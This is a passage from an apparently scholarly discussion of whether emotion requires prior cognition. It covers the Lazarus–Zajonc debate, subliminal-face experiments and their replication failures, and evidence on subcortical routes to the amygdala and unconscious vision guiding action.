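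Lazarus replied to the charge partly by arguing that Zajonc had the same problem, since neither man could look inside a person and establish whether an appraisal had occurred. This is a fair point about the octagons, because participants must have kept some trace of the shapes they had seen. But Lazarus's position was harder to defend. He claimed that affect never arises without cognition, while Zajonc claimed only that it *sometimes* does, and so needed just one clear case.

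Lazarus also argued that his theory was simpler. If drugs could produce emotions directly, he reasoned, we would need one principle for emotions that come from appraisal and another for those that come from chemistry. But simplicity is a reason to prefer a theory only if it explains the facts as well as its rivals do. Finally, he wrote that nothing in the evidence from infants or animals contradicted him. The lack of contrary evidence means little until we know what would count as contrary evidence.

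Lazarus's comparison of appraisal to a microbe suggests what was missing from the dispute, a sign of appraisal that is independent of the emotion. Researchers would need one to test whether emotion requires appraisal. Lazarus used the comparison for another purpose. Critics had asked how appraisal could be both the cause of an emotion and a part of it, and he replied that a microbe causes a disease and remains present throughout it, and that the disease ends when the microbe is gone. But doctors can also look for a microbe in the blood without first asking whether the patient is ill, so they can find healthy people who carry it and sick people who have the same symptoms without it.

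Kappas notes that many appraisal researchers have asked people to recall how they evaluated an event. Such questionnaires can't capture the whole evaluation, because by the researchers' own theory much of it was never accessible to awareness. He recommends experiments that alter different kinds of appraisal and record behaviour, bodily changes and brain activity as well as what people report. These experiments could test predictions about which appraisals lead to fear and which to anger. But they could count against the claim that appraisal is *always* necessary only if appraisal theorists agreed beforehand not to explain every failure by another, unmeasured appraisal. Zajonc's charge against that claim, as Lazarus defended it, seems right.

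### What counts as cognition and what counts as emotion

Leventhal and Scherer (1987) concluded that the dispute was largely one of definition, and most later commentators have agreed. Two words caused the trouble.

The disagreement was partly about the meaning of "cognition". According to Murphy and Zajonc (1993), in *Affect, Cognition, and Awareness*, Lazarus counted even purely sensory processes as cognitive, while others keep the word for processes that transform what the senses deliver. Suppose a newborn baby tastes sugar and relaxes. Both sides could agree on everything that happened in the baby's mouth and brain, yet the baby's pleasure would depend on cognition under the first definition and be an example of affect without cognition under the second.

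Lazarus's disagreement with the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux was of this kind. LeDoux had described a route by which signals pass from the thalamus to the amygdala without going through the cortex. It allows a quick, crude judgement of danger, which a slower analysis can correct. LeDoux wrote that the brain can compute the emotional significance of a stimulus without help from cognitive computations. Lazarus accepted that the route existed but objected to this description, because he thought that computing a stimulus's significance means evaluating it, and that evaluation is cognition.

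Lazarus sometimes defined appraisal more narrowly. The biologist Niko Tinbergen had described fowl that distinguish danger from safety through an inborn mechanism. Lazarus wondered whether to call this appraisal, and thought it most sensible to limit the term to evaluations that an animal has learned. But if a bird's inborn alarm is fear, then under this definition it is an emotion without appraisal, and his theory is false. To save the theory, he would have to say that the bird isn't afraid or count the inborn mechanism as appraisal.

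Zajonc had a similar difficulty with the octagons, because the brain's use of a stored trace looks like cognition even on the narrower definition. Murphy and Zajonc avoided this by defining the terms by the kind of answer people gave, so that expressing a preference counted as an affective reaction and judging whether something was familiar, symmetrical or large counted as a cognitive one. This rule is convenient for designing experiments, but it doesn't show that different processes produce the two kinds of answer.

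The other troublesome word was "emotion". Zajonc had set aside emotions such as anger and guilt, which were the ones that interested Lazarus. Lazarus held that people feel an emotion only when they have something to gain or lose. A student who finds one black octagon slightly nicer than another has nothing obvious to gain or lose. So even a flawless octagon experiment would not refute a theory about anger. Nor would a good theory of anger show that people have to recognise a shape before they like it.

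Kappas also thinks that Zajonc confused preference with emotion. He uses Arnold's distinction between liking something and being drawn to it. Someone who has just eaten a large meal may still like chocolate but not want any, or even find the thought of it unpleasant. Arnold counted only the felt pull or repulsion as an emotion.

Kappas goes further and argues that Zajonc's findings are what Arnold would have expected. Arnold wrote in 1960 that we may like or dislike something even before we can identify it. She called this reaction to the sensation itself a feeling rather than an emotion, and thought that the fuller appraisal that follows identification can quickly override it. Kappas blames Lazarus for some of the later confusion, because he popularised the phrase "cognitive appraisal". Lazarus explained in 2001 that he had used it to stress the complex, conscious judgement that he thought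 appraisal must often involve. By then he was more impressed that appraisal can be instantaneous.

The comparison with Arnold shows that a psychologist can accept both appraisal theory and Zajonc's findings. It is weaker evidence that her theory is correct, because the theory allows some affective reactions to come before identification and others after it. The theory would also have been consistent with the results if Kunst-Wilson and Zajonc had found that people prefer only the octagons they recognise.

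Leventhal and Scherer proposed that psychologists ask what kind of processing produces a given emotion, instead of whether emotion needs cognition. They distinguished three levels of processing. At the sensory-motor level, inborn mechanisms respond to simple features such as a loud noise. A hiker might jump at a sudden crash in the bushes. At the schematic level, people react to something because they have learned to associate it with past experiences. The hiker's stomach might tighten at a smell she remembers from an earlier encounter with a bear. At the conceptual level, people reason about something. The hiker might become nervous after reading a notice about bears at the start of the trail. Lazarus and Zajonc could both accept this description, and would disagree only about whether the jump involves cognition and whether it is an emotion.

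### What is left once the terms are fixed

Some questions of fact remain. One, if we take "cognition" in the narrow sense, is whether people have affective reactions to things before they recognise them, or without ever recognising them. Zajonc said they do, and Arnold had said the same about liking. Lazarus had no strong reason to deny it, since he thought that automatic evaluations tend to be hasty and vague. Even if Zajonc was right, it would still be unclear whether fear and anger can start this way, or only mild liking and disliking.

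If we define "cognition" broadly, both the rabbit's reaction to the snake and the preference for previously shown octagons involve it. Almost the only possible exceptions are cases that require no evaluation, such as a change of mood caused by a drug. Redefining "cognition" can't settle whether drugs act on mood directly, because that is a question about the brain.

Lazarus and Zajonc also disagreed about how separate emotion and cognition are. Lazarus argued that each involves so much of the nervous system that it makes little sense to assign them to different parts of the brain. Zajonc thought they were partly independent. The question is one of degree, and psychologists still disagree about it. Winkielman, Inzlicht and Harmon-Jones (2015), in *Preferences and motivations with and without inferences*, defended the distinction against the neuroscientist Luiz Pessoa, who regards emotion and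 cognition as closely intertwined. Robert Levenson, looking back on the debate, thought its resolution included a good deal of "both", as usually happens in either/or controversies.

### What the debate implies about awareness

Lazarus had believed in unconscious appraisal since the 1950s, but he rejected the idea that emotions occur without *cognition*. In 2000 the political scientist George Marcus wrote that Lazarus had been sceptical that emotional processes occur outside awareness, apparently taking "cognition" to mean conscious thought. Kappas quotes Marcus's statement as an example of how people misremember the debate.

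Whether a reaction involves cognition and whether the person consciously feels it are separate questions, so four combinations are possible. The table shows each man's view of them, using his own sense of "cognition".

| | Cognition comes first | No cognition comes first |
|---|---|---|
| The person feels the reaction | Lazarus: true of every emotion, though the appraisal may be unconscious. Zajonc: common, as when someone gets a joke. | Lazarus: impossible for an emotion. Zajonc: possible, as when someone likes a shape without recognising it. |
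| The person does not feel the reaction | Lazarus: unconscious appraisal can affect the body and behaviour, but it is awkward to call the result an emotion. Zajonc: possible, since neither affect nor cognition has to be conscious. | Lazarus: not an emotion. Zajonc: possible. |

Zajonc and Lazarus argued mostly about the two columns. A broader definition of cognition moves the octagon preference from the right-hand column to the left, but it can't move a reaction from one row to the other, because what a person feels, if anything, when they like a shape doesn't depend on what psychologists call the process that led to the preference.

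The experiment by Lazarus and McCleary shows how little Lazarus and Zajonc's disagreement had to do with awareness. In 1991 Lazarus still regarded people's skin responses to syllables that had been paired with shock, and that they had misnamed, as evidence of unconscious appraisal, which is a form of cognition. Murphy, Monahan and Zajonc (1995), in *Additivity of Nonconscious Affect*, listed the experiment among results that are hard to explain without nonconscious affect. Both psychologists therefore used it to support their theories, and both assumed that the participants had not been aware of the syllables. Eriksen's objection that participants might have seen individual letters is equally a problem for both.

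Settling the dispute either way would not tell us whether a particular person had experienced the stimulus or their own reaction to it. If Lazarus was right that every emotion begins with an appraisal, we can infer from someone's fear that they evaluated something as dangerous, but not that they were aware of the danger, because appraisals can be unconscious. If Zajonc was right, people can react to a thing before they recognise it, but they might still be fully aware of it, as the walker is aware of the dark shape in the woods.

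### Whether a feeling can be unconscious

People use the phrase "unconscious affect" for at least three different things. Murphy and colleagues point out that someone may be unaware of an affective reaction's cause, its object, or the feeling itself. A man with a phobia of spiders knows that he is afraid of spiders but may not know how the fear began. Someone with free-floating anxiety knows neither its cause nor its object, but may be acutely aware of feeling anxious. Kunst-Wilson and Zajonc's participants were more like the man with the phobia, because they could say which octagon they preferred but did not know why.

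Only the third kind would be an affective reaction that nobody feels. Sigmund Freud seems to have been unsure whether such a reaction is possible. Murphy and colleagues quote a 1915 passage in which he wrote that it is surely the essence of an emotion that we are aware of it, but then remarked that psychoanalysts habitually speak of unconscious love, hate and anger.

One argument in favour is that feeling is only part of an emotion. In Klaus Scherer's theory, which Emotion Researcher's *Feelings, and the Multicomponential Approach to Emotions* summarises, an emotion has five components: appraisal, bodily changes, a tendency to act, expression in the face and voice, and subjective feeling. If the first four can occur without the fifth, a reaction could resemble anger in every way except that the person does not feel angry. We might even have to assume such reactions to explain how people behave.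 For example, a man might bang the cupboard doors and answer his wife curtly, but sincerely deny that he is angry. His behaviour makes very little sense unless he is.

Lazarus accepted unconscious appraisals but thought that an unconscious emotion was "logically and empirically very awkward", because an emotion is an experience as well as a process. He also thought that psychologists didn't need the idea. Freud had proposed that unconscious anxiety signals the mind to defend itself against a threatening thought. Lazarus replied that an unconscious appraisal of threat would be enough to set off the defence, without any unfelt anxiety. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that appraisal is sufficient for emotion, since here a person appraises a threat and no emotion follows.

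There are other ways to explain the man in the kitchen. He may feel angry and not want to admit it, even when asked sincerely. He may feel tense and hot without realising that this is anger, just as the patient P4 had sensations in his blind area that he never connected with the screen. Or, if Block is right that people can have experiences they can't report, he may feel something he can't put into words. In all three cases he has a feeling that he is unwilling or unable to identify, and he would behave the same way.

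A further objection is that a reaction without feeling may not deserve to be called affective. Bacteria swim towards sugar, but few people would say that bacteria like it. If a hidden picture makes someone slightly more inclined to approach whatever comes next, perhaps the brain has merely sorted the picture into "good" or "bad". Believers in unfelt affect can answer that in people, unlike bacteria, the same bodily changes and tendencies usually come with a feeling, so the same name is reasonable when the feeling is missing.

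Part of the disagreement is about words. A feeling, in the ordinary sense, is something a person experiences, so an unconscious feeling is a contradiction. But there is no contradiction in having an affective reaction without a feeling, and whether that ever happens is a question of fact. Lazarus's remark about awkwardness is a good reason to be careful with the word "emotion", but it can't rule out such reactions.

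An unfelt affective reaction is harder to test for than unconscious perception. With a hidden digit, the experimenter knows what was on the screen and can count how often the participant's forced choices are right. Nobody has an independent record of what the participant felt, so there is no correct answer to score and no way to calculate d′ for the feeling itself. The closest test would be to show people hidden pleasant and unpleasant pictures and ask after each one whether they felt better or worse than a moment before. If their answers were unrelated to the pictures, but their behaviour or bodies still reacted differently to the two kinds, that would be some evidence of an unfelt affective reaction. However, the pictures might have changed how they felt too slightly for them to notice, or too briefly to last until they answered.

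## Later tests of whether feeling comes before recognition, from 1993

Zajonc had come close to running such a test himself. In 1993 he and Murphy flashed smiling and angry faces too briefly for people to notice and measured whether the faces changed how much people liked something unrelated, but they did not ask how anyone felt. Their results became some of the best-known evidence for affective primacy, partly because neuroscientists had just found a route through the brain that seemed to explain them.

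### Hidden faces

In the first study, 32 students rated how much they liked unfamiliar Chinese characters on a scale from 1 to 5. A face appeared before some of the characters, for 4 milliseconds in one group and for one second in the other. The character then masked the face and stayed on the screen for two seconds. Ten characters appeared twice, once after a smile and once after a scowl from the same person, so a difference between the two ratings could not be due to the character or the person.

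Ratings of the characters averaged 3.46 after a 4-millisecond smile and 2.70 after a 4-millisecond scowl, compared with 3.06 after a random polygon or no picture. When people could see the faces clearly, smiles did not raise the ratings.

Murphy and Zajonc also tested whether any hidden picture would have this effect. They ran four more studies, each with 32 students, using similar characters and the same durations. They changed the question in all four studies and the pictures in three. In each pair of ratings below, the first number is for the picture named first.

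| What people judged | Pictures compared | Ratings after 4 ms | Ratings after 1 second |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much they liked the character | Smiling, angry face | 3.46, 2.70 | 3.02, 3.28 |
| Whether it stood for something good | Smiling, angry face | 3.28, 2.61 | 2.84, 2.77 |
| Whether it stood for something large | Large, small shape | 3.93, 3.87 | 4.01, 3.05 |
| How symmetrical it was | Symmetrical, irregular shape | 2.09, 2.13 | 2.28, 2.09 |
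| Whether it stood for something feminine | Female, male face | 2.67, 2.66 | 3.19, 2.74 |

The emotional faces made a difference only when shown for 4 milliseconds, and the other pictures only when shown for a full second. Murphy and Zajonc concluded that the brain needs less information to tell good from bad than to judge size, symmetry or sex. They thought the faces had no effect at a full second because someone who sees a scowling man knows what the unpleasant feeling is about, whereas a feeling with no known source can affect how people judge whatever they see next. What people notice later, such as that the man is handsome, could also weaken their first reaction.

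To test the idea of dilution, the researchers compared the three most attractive faces with the three least attractive. As predicted, attractiveness mattered only when the faces were visible. But in the second study, the six visible faces they compared had a large effect, with ratings of 3.56 after smiles and 2.53 after scowls, while all ten together had almost none. Dilution does not explain this difference, because the remaining four faces, of middling attractiveness, must have had the opposite effect, with ratings of about 1.8 after smiles and 3.1 after scowls.

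These studies show how little exposure to a face is enough to sway a judgement, but none shows that the affective reaction came first. The brain goes on processing a face long after a 4-millisecond flash has ended, and people had at least two seconds before they gave a rating. In a 1984 experiment by John Seamon and colleagues, which Murphy and Zajonc cite, people preferred shapes they had seen before about 60% of the time, however long the shapes had been shown, but could not reliably recognise them after exposures of less than 8 milliseconds. This suggests that preference needs less exposure than recognition does, but it doesn't show which starts sooner either.

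### What people could tell about the faces

Nobody in the 4-millisecond group of the first study reported noticing the faces. Murphy and Zajonc also gave everyone a forced-choice test, in which a face flashed for 4 milliseconds before a character and people then had to pick that face from a pair. They were right on 5.78 of 12 trials, about chance. But the two faces always had the same expression, so the test showed only that people could not tell one smiling person from another. Under Stockart and colleagues' rule, people should have had to tell a smile from a scowl, since that difference had changed the ratings.

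The sixth study came closer to this. When one of the two faces smiled and the other scowled, participants were right on 7.19 of 12 trials, or 60%. When the expressions matched, they were right on 46%, whether or not the two faces were of the same sex. So participants could, to some extent, discriminate the feature that had influenced the ratings. Murphy and Zajonc took this as more evidence of unconscious affect, because participants in the earlier tests had insisted they couldn't see anything. Eriksen would have taken it as a sign of awareness. The hidden faces fall between the objective and subjective thresholds, as blindsight does, and people will disagree about how to interpret them for the same reasons.

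A smile may simply be easier to see than differences in size or sex, which would also explain why expression had an effect when they did not. White teeth, for example, make a bright patch in the middle of a face. In her 1990 dissertation, Murphy had found that people shown faces very briefly could tell happiness from anger, fear, disgust and sadness, but could not tell those four apart. She and Zajonc inferred that the early reaction distinguishes only good from bad, and conceded that a specific emotion such as fear may require some appraisal. But people would show the same pattern if they noticed only the teeth. A fairer comparison would have used a non-emotional feature as conspicuous as a smile.

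### Attempts to repeat the result

Murphy and colleagues, from Zajonc's own group, repeated the effect in four studies that combined hidden faces with mere exposure. People first saw Chinese characters up to three times each, then rated characters that followed a positive face, a negative face or no face. The characters in the first phase and the faces in the second appeared for either 4 milliseconds or a second. The faces again changed people's ratings only when they were hidden.

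Other researchers have had less success. Kemps, Erauw and Vandierendonck (1996), in *The affective primacy hypothesis*, tested 40 students with Korean characters, using both faces and photographs of pleasant and unpleasant scenes. Neither had a reliable effect on the ratings when shown for 4 milliseconds. Faces changed the ratings once shown for 30 milliseconds, and scenes once shown for 100.

Kemps and colleagues did not think they had refuted affective primacy, because a 4-millisecond face might produce a reaction too weak to change a rating. With only ten people at each duration, they could also have missed a real effect. Happy and angry faces shown for a full second did change the ratings, which is harder for Murphy and Zajonc to explain because such faces had not done so in their 1993 study.

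According to a 2021 post on the blog Replication Index, the psychologist Keith Payne could not reproduce the 1993 pattern either. In the task he later developed, people's ratings shifted even though they could see the faces. The blogger, who also doubts the original statistics, had tried something like the sixth study with pictures of beautiful beaches and dirty toilets. People could not use their feelings to pick out the picture they had been shown. A researcher who commented on the post described at least five attempts that closely followed the 1993 methods but failed to reproduce the results, and knew of no success outside Zajonc's group. These are informal accounts of unpublished work, so nobody can check how good the attempts were. Still, the effect of 4-millisecond faces is too unreliable to give much support to affective primacy.

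### LeDoux's two routes to the amygdala

Murphy and Zajonc also relied on the direct route from the thalamus to the amygdala that LeDoux and Lazarus had disagreed about. This route crosses a single synapse, the junction between two nerve cells, while a longer route runs through the cortex. Kemps and colleagues explain that the crude signal from the direct route prepares the amygdala for the fuller signal from the longer route. According to Murphy and Zajonc, the amygdala can respond up to 40 milliseconds sooner than the hippocampus, which they treated as part of the cognitive system. They concluded that this anatomy lets us "like something even without knowing what it is".

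The experiments behind this were on other animals, mostly rats, and were about danger rather than liking. In one from 1989, LeDoux and colleagues removed rats' visual cortex and found that the animals could still learn that a light predicted a shock. Storbeck, Robinson and McCourt (2006), in *Semantic Processing Precedes Affect Retrieval*, point out that the rats only had to distinguish light from darkness. Animals seem to need the cortex to tell apart two similar signals, such as a high tone and a low one, and a smile and a scowl are at least as hard to tell apart.

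Two studies in 1998 looked for a similar reaction in people. John Morris and colleagues repeatedly paired an angry face with a burst of unpleasant noise, then masked that face with a neutral one. The right amygdala responded more to this masked face than to a masked angry face they had never paired with the noise. Paul Whalen and colleagues masked fearful and happy faces after 33 milliseconds and found more amygdala activity for the fearful ones. In 1999, Morris and colleagues reported that activity in the right amygdala rose and fell with activity in the superior colliculus and in the pulvinar, a part of the thalamus involved in vision. They proposed that signals travelled through these two regions to the amygdala without going through the cortex.

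The proposal was reasonable, but these scans could not establish it. They measured changes in blood flow, which are far too slow to show whether a signal reached the amygdala 40 milliseconds early. Areas can also be active together because the cortex influences all of them.

People may also have been aware of the faces. Lähteenmäki, Hyönä and colleagues (2015), in *Affective Processing Requires Awareness*, note that Whalen's group judged awareness from interviews after the experiment, and Morris's from people's failure to tell the faces apart. When Lähteenmäki and colleagues showed masked faces for 40 milliseconds and asked about each one, people reported at least a glimpse of 95% of them. They used different masks, but Whalen's group showed faces for nearly as long.

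### Whether people have a fast visual route

The proposed route in people runs from the eye to the superior colliculus, then to the pulvinar and then to the amygdala. With so few stages, it could carry only a coarse picture. *Analysis of convolutional neural networks reveals the computational properties* (2023) describes it as a possible source of rapid reactions to signs of danger, such as fearful faces.

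In 2010 Luiz Pessoa and Ralph Adolphs argued that no route to the amygdala independent of the cortex has been found in primates. According to Lähteenmäki and colleagues, signals from the superior colliculus arrive in one part of the pulvinar, the fibres to the amygdala leave from another, and nobody had described a connection between the two. Both parts also exchange signals with the cortex, so the pulvinar may be working with the cortex rather than bypassing it.

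In *An auditory "low road" for threat processing in humans*, Cinca-Tomás, Kosteletou-Kassotaki and colleagues (2026) defend the visual route. They cite tracts between the visual thalamus and the amygdala, and patients whose visual cortex is damaged on both sides but whose amygdala still responds to blurred fearful faces. Findings from patients with affective blindsight are weaker evidence about other people, because the patients' brains may have formed new connections after the injury.

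Recordings from inside the brain are much better suited to measuring timing. Lähteenmäki and colleagues cite recordings in which the human amygdala responded to emotional pictures after about 200 milliseconds, whereas areas of the visual cortex distinguished between objects after about 100. On those timings, the amygdala would be too slow for affective primacy. But *Investigating the hemiretinal asymmetry in emotion processing* (2024) cites human recordings in which the amygdala responded to blurred fearful faces within about 72 milliseconds.

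That is early enough to make a fast route plausible, but not to rule out a quick pass through the cortex, since Storbeck and colleagues cite brainwave studies in which people's responses to different categories of picture diverged after 70 to 80 milliseconds. The 2024 study also found no significant difference, on its measure of the fast route, between responses to blurred fearful faces and responses to sharp or unfiltered ones. This fits poorly with the idea that the route carries only coarse information, though a failure to find a difference is weak evidence.

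The newest evidence is about hearing. *A Direct Auditory Subcortical Route to the Amygdala Associated with Fear* (Kosteletou-Kassotaki, Cinca-Tomás and colleagues, 2026) used brain scans to trace possible fibres from the auditory thalamus to the amygdala, a connection that researchers had previously shown only in other animals. Later that year, Cinca-Tomás and colleagues tested whether such a route helps people react to threatening sounds. Participants heard a man's voice and a woman's voice, and an unpleasant noise often followed one of them. The loudness of each voice fluctuated either quickly, as in a scream, or slowly.

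During this training, but not before it, the brain's response about 50 milliseconds after a voice began was larger for fast fluctuations than for slow ones. In a separate group, people with a stronger connection between the right auditory thalamus and the amygdala showed a larger amygdala response to the threatening voice when it fluctuated quickly. The strength of the connection between the thalamus and the auditory cortex did not predict the size of that response.

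These results support a direct auditory route in people, but it's less clear that the earliest reaction was to the threat. One analysis found an early difference between the threatening voice and the safe one, but when the researchers isolated the response at 50 milliseconds, it was just as large for the safe voice. People may have become more alert to all rapidly fluctuating sounds once they expected the noise. The pupils also seemed to react differently to the two voices early on, but that difference was present from the moment the sound began, before anyone could have responded. Participants heard the voices clearly and indicated which side they came from, so the study does not test whether a threat can affect someone who is unaware of it.

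### The argument that the brain must categorise first

Storbeck and colleagues accept that people can react to things they can't consciously identify, but deny that the brain can evaluate an object before working out what it is. In their account, the visual cortex unconsciously combines the object's features, then categorises and identifies it. The amygdala and other areas can retrieve whether the object is good or bad only after that. Storbeck and colleagues think cognition has primacy both because it finishes sooner and because evaluation can't start without it.

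Their best evidence comes from experiments that interfere with the inferotemporal cortex, the late stage of the visual system that helps us recognise objects. In 1987 Masaji Fukuda and colleagues temporarily cooled this area in monkeys until it stopped working properly. The monkeys became worse at choosing rewarding objects, such as bananas, over unrewarding ones, and cells in the amygdala became worse at distinguishing food from other things. But inferotemporal cells do not respond differently to good and bad objects, so it seems that this area identifies objects and other areas assess their value.

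This is good evidence that monkeys need the inferotemporal cortex to tell a banana from a ball, but weaker evidence that they need it to respond to simpler cues, such as the movement that startled Zajonc's rabbit.

Storbeck and colleagues also describe a patient, LF, whose brain damage had cut the connections from this part of his visual cortex to his amygdala. He could no longer recognise faces, and pictures of naked women did not arouse him, although erotic stories did. But Murphy and Zajonc had cited the same 1984 paper on LF to support the opposing view, because his skin still reacted to the faces of people he knew. R. M. Bauer, who wrote the paper, suggested that a second visual pathway had survived and could register a face's emotional significance. LF's case therefore shows that some affective reactions depend on the damaged connections, though others may not.

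LF also came to prefer faces he had seen before. If he could do this without the connections to his amygdala, the mere exposure effect probably doesn't work through the amygdala, as Zajonc had come to think it did. Storbeck and colleagues attribute the effect to the visual cortex, which responds less strongly to a shape it has already processed. Their explanation is close to the one based on ease of processing, except that they count the cortex's response as a kind of recognition.

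To show why identification should come first, they imagine a man called Jim walking in a national park. He should run from a bear, freeze at a snake and swat a mosquito, so knowing only that something nearby was bad would be almost useless to him. This is a good argument about what Jim should do next, but in the first fraction of a second he could usefully stop, tense his muscles and look, whichever animal it was.

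Much of the disagreement is about what "knowing what something is" means. Storbeck and colleagues say the visual cortex has identified an object when it responds distinctively to that object from any angle or distance. By that standard, it can identify a meaningless octagon that the person does not consciously recognise. Storbeck and colleagues could therefore accept Zajonc's finding about the octagons, although they reject his claim that the liking comes from an independent and faster system.

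### Five experiments with a question after each picture

Lähteenmäki and colleagues thought earlier researchers had been too quick to assume that brief pictures were invisible. In five experiments with 178 people, they showed masked pictures for 10 to 80 milliseconds. After each trial, some or all of the participants rated how clearly they had seen the picture on a four-point scale.

In the first experiment, the pictures showed puppies, snakes, desserts, rotten food and similar things. In one block of trials people decided whether each was pleasant or unpleasant, and in another whether it was an animal or an object. Accuracy depended on what they said they had seen:

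| What people reported | Correct on "animal or object?" | Correct on "pleasant or unpleasant?" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 51% |
| A glimpse | 67% | 63% |
| Something they thought they could identify | 94% | 91% |
| A clear picture | 97% | 96% |

When people reported seeing nothing, they could only guess whether something was pleasant or unpleasant and whether it was an animal or an object. They could tell pleasant from unpleasant only when they could also tell animals from objects, and judging pleasantness took about 70 milliseconds longer. With happy and fearful faces, they took 120 milliseconds longer to judge the expression than the sex. In a third experiment, people who reported only a glimpse could tell snakes from spiders 73% of the time, but pleasant things from unpleasant ones only 58% of the time.

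The last two experiments used an indirect measure, which made them more like Murphy and Zajonc's. A masked picture appeared before a visible one, and people judged the visible one as quickly as they could. Masked pictures shown for 80 milliseconds sped up responses to visible pictures of the same kind, but those shown for 10 milliseconds or reported as unseen did not. Lähteenmäki and colleagues concluded that affective recognition requires both awareness and prior recognition of what the object is.

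The finding about awareness is strong for direct judgements. The indirect tests are weaker, because only eight people in each group rated what they had seen. The researchers also chose their sample sizes to detect an effect as large as earlier studies had reported. Their meta-analysis suggests that such effects were larger when researchers checked awareness less carefully, so they could have missed a real but much smaller effect.

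Inferring the order of the two processes from reaction times is harder. Pressing a key for "unpleasant" about 800 milliseconds after seeing a snake is a considered judgement, and it may come long after the person first feels alarm. The questions may also differ in difficulty, since it is usually easier to tell whether something is an animal than whether it is pleasant. Zajonc had made the same objection to Nakashima's experiment of 1909. Lähteenmäki and colleagues reply that the difference in reaction times appeared with several kinds of picture and question, and that people judged the same pictures both ways. This rules out some explanations based on differences between the pictures, but the questions may still have differed in difficulty.

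They also found that pictures that took longer to categorise took longer to evaluate, and they argue from this that affective recognition must wait for semantic recognition. The correlation was only 0.31 in the first experiment, and there was none for faces. The two times would also be correlated if the processes ran side by side but both had to wait for the same early stages of vision. So the experiments are better evidence against a special, faster route for emotional judgements than for a fixed sequence.

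A defender of affective primacy can also say that these people were judging whether a picture was pleasant, which is different from having a reaction to it. The researchers recorded no sweating, heart rate or brain activity, and they acknowledge that some such response might occur without awareness. Their model also allows for affective processing before awareness. In it, signals sweep forward through the visual cortex, which categorises the object, and on to the amygdala. The person becomes aware of the object only when later stages send signals back. A fencer might start to parry during the first sweep, before she has consciously seen the blade. The researchers deny that affective processing occurs without awareness following, or before the visual cortex has categorised the object.

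### LeDoux on defensive responses and fear

LeDoux later concluded that the word "fear" had caused much of the confusion, and that he had contributed to it. In *Coming to Terms with Fear* (2014), he distinguished the brain circuits that detect threats and produce defensive responses from the conscious experience of being afraid. When a rat hears a tone that has often come before a shock, circuits involving the amygdala make it freeze and change its heart rate. People have similar circuits. But LeDoux argued that the feeling of fear depends on areas of the cortex that are also involved in other conscious experiences, and arises when a person is aware of being in danger. He suggested calling the pairing of tones with shocks "threat conditioning" instead of "fear conditioning".

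If LeDoux is right, the direct route to the amygdala might make a hiker freeze at a curved shape on the path, but she would not be afraid until she understood that she was in danger. James also put the bodily reaction before the feeling, but for LeDoux, perceiving that reaction is only one ingredient of fear. Zajonc could still count the freezing as affect, whereas Lazarus would not have counted it as an emotion.

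In 2013 Justin Feinstein and colleagues reported some direct evidence that people can feel fear without the amygdala. Three people with damage to it on both sides panicked when they inhaled air containing 35% carbon dioxide. It is harder to show the reverse, that the defensive circuits can respond while a person feels nothing. The evidence for that comes largely from masked pictures and patients with blindsight, so it is open to the same doubts about what people experienced.

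LeDoux and the psychiatrist Daniel Pine argued in 2016 that the distinction between defensive behaviour and the feeling of fear helps to explain why drugs that make rats less timid have often worked less well than hoped in people with anxiety. A drug might calm the defensive circuits but leave the feeling largely as it was. That would fit LeDoux's theory, but drugs that work in rats fail in people for many other reasons. Michael Fanselow and Zachary Pennington disputed the distinction in 2018. They argued that a single circuit could produce both the behaviour and the feeling, and that scientists should not treat what people say about their fear as a better measure of it than what they do.

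## How late conscious vision arrives and which actions come first

The fencer who starts to parry before she consciously sees the blade does see it a moment later, so researchers only have to find out whether the response or the experience began first. They can easily time the start of a movement, but the start of an experience is harder to time, and estimates for vision range from about an eighth of a second to almost half a second after the stimulus appears.

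### Eye movements and reaching

In 2006 Holle Kirchner and Simon Thorpe showed people two pictures at once, only one of which contained an animal. People could start moving their eyes towards the animal in less than 150 milliseconds. In a later study with faces, participants could do it in about 100. Signals from the eye take about 50 milliseconds to reach V1, so the brain has roughly 50 milliseconds left to find the face and start the eye muscles.

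Most researchers agree that people don't consciously see something until at least about 120 milliseconds after it appears, although Semir Zeki has disagreed. Until then, signals are still making their first pass forward through the visual cortex, and feedback from later areas does not yet seem to shape perception. If that is right, the eyes start moving towards a face before the person sees it, which makes this one of the clearest examples of a response that comes before experience. The example is limited because the participants had consciously decided beforehand to look for faces. A simple feature that faces tend to share may also have guided their eyes, so the result doesn't show that they had unconsciously recognised a face.

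Melvyn Goodale and David Milner think vision can guide the hand without awareness too. In their theory, two processing streams leave the early visual cortex. The dorsal stream runs towards the top of the brain and guides movements from moment to moment, largely unconsciously. The ventral stream runs along the underside, works more slowly, and produces the conscious perception that people use to think and plan.

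Much of their evidence came from a patient, DF, whose ventral stream was damaged. She could not show with her hand how big an object was, but when she reached for it, her grip opened to fit. She could also post a card through a slot, although she seemed not to perceive the slot's angle.

*Scepticism about Unconscious Perception is the Default Hypothesis* (Phillips 2021) describes simpler explanations of DF's performance. Each time DF grasped an object, she felt and saw whether she had got it right, and could adjust her next grasp. She got no such feedback when she only indicated the object's size. In 2012 Thomas Schenk used mirrors to remove the feedback, and DF then grasped no better than her size estimates predicted. When she posted a card through the slot, she may have steered it clear of the edges as if they were obstacles, which would not require her to perceive the slot's orientation.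 Researchers still argue about both results. Even if Goodale and Milner are right about DF, she never comes to see the shape, so her case doesn't show action coming before the experience of shape.

Healthy people provide better evidence about timing. In 2000 Laure Pisella and colleagues asked people to point at a target that sometimes jumped while the hand was moving. In movements that took less than 300 milliseconds, the hand often followed the target even when the person did not intend it to, whereas in slower movements people did what they intended. A patient with damage to the dorsal stream made no fast corrections, as Goodale and Milner's theory predicts.

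Phillips compares these corrections to those of an automatic pilot and doubts that they involve perception by the person. Berger and Mylopoulos, in *Default Hypotheses in the Study of Perception*, answer that DF's reaches take longer than 300 milliseconds, and that unconscious vision can serve a person's intentions at this speed. Phillips responds that healthy people control their slower movements with conscious information, which DF is supposed to lack, so her movements might remain automatic however long they take.

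The swerving hand is weaker evidence than it seems. It shows that people could not stop the correction in time, but they may already have seen the target jump. Someone who knocks a glass off a table may likewise watch it fall and still be too slow to catch it. The sharp division between the two streams is also doubtful. *Contributions of magno- and parvocellular channels to conscious and non-conscious vision* (Breitmeyer, 2014) reviews evidence that both contribute to conscious vision.

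### Later events that change how earlier ones look

Researchers have tried to find out when people become conscious of something by looking for the latest moment at which its appearance can still be changed. In a simple example from Michel (2020), a green disc appears very briefly, a red one replaces it, and people see a single yellow disc. The red disc changes how the green one looks even though it comes later, an effect psychologists call *postdiction*.

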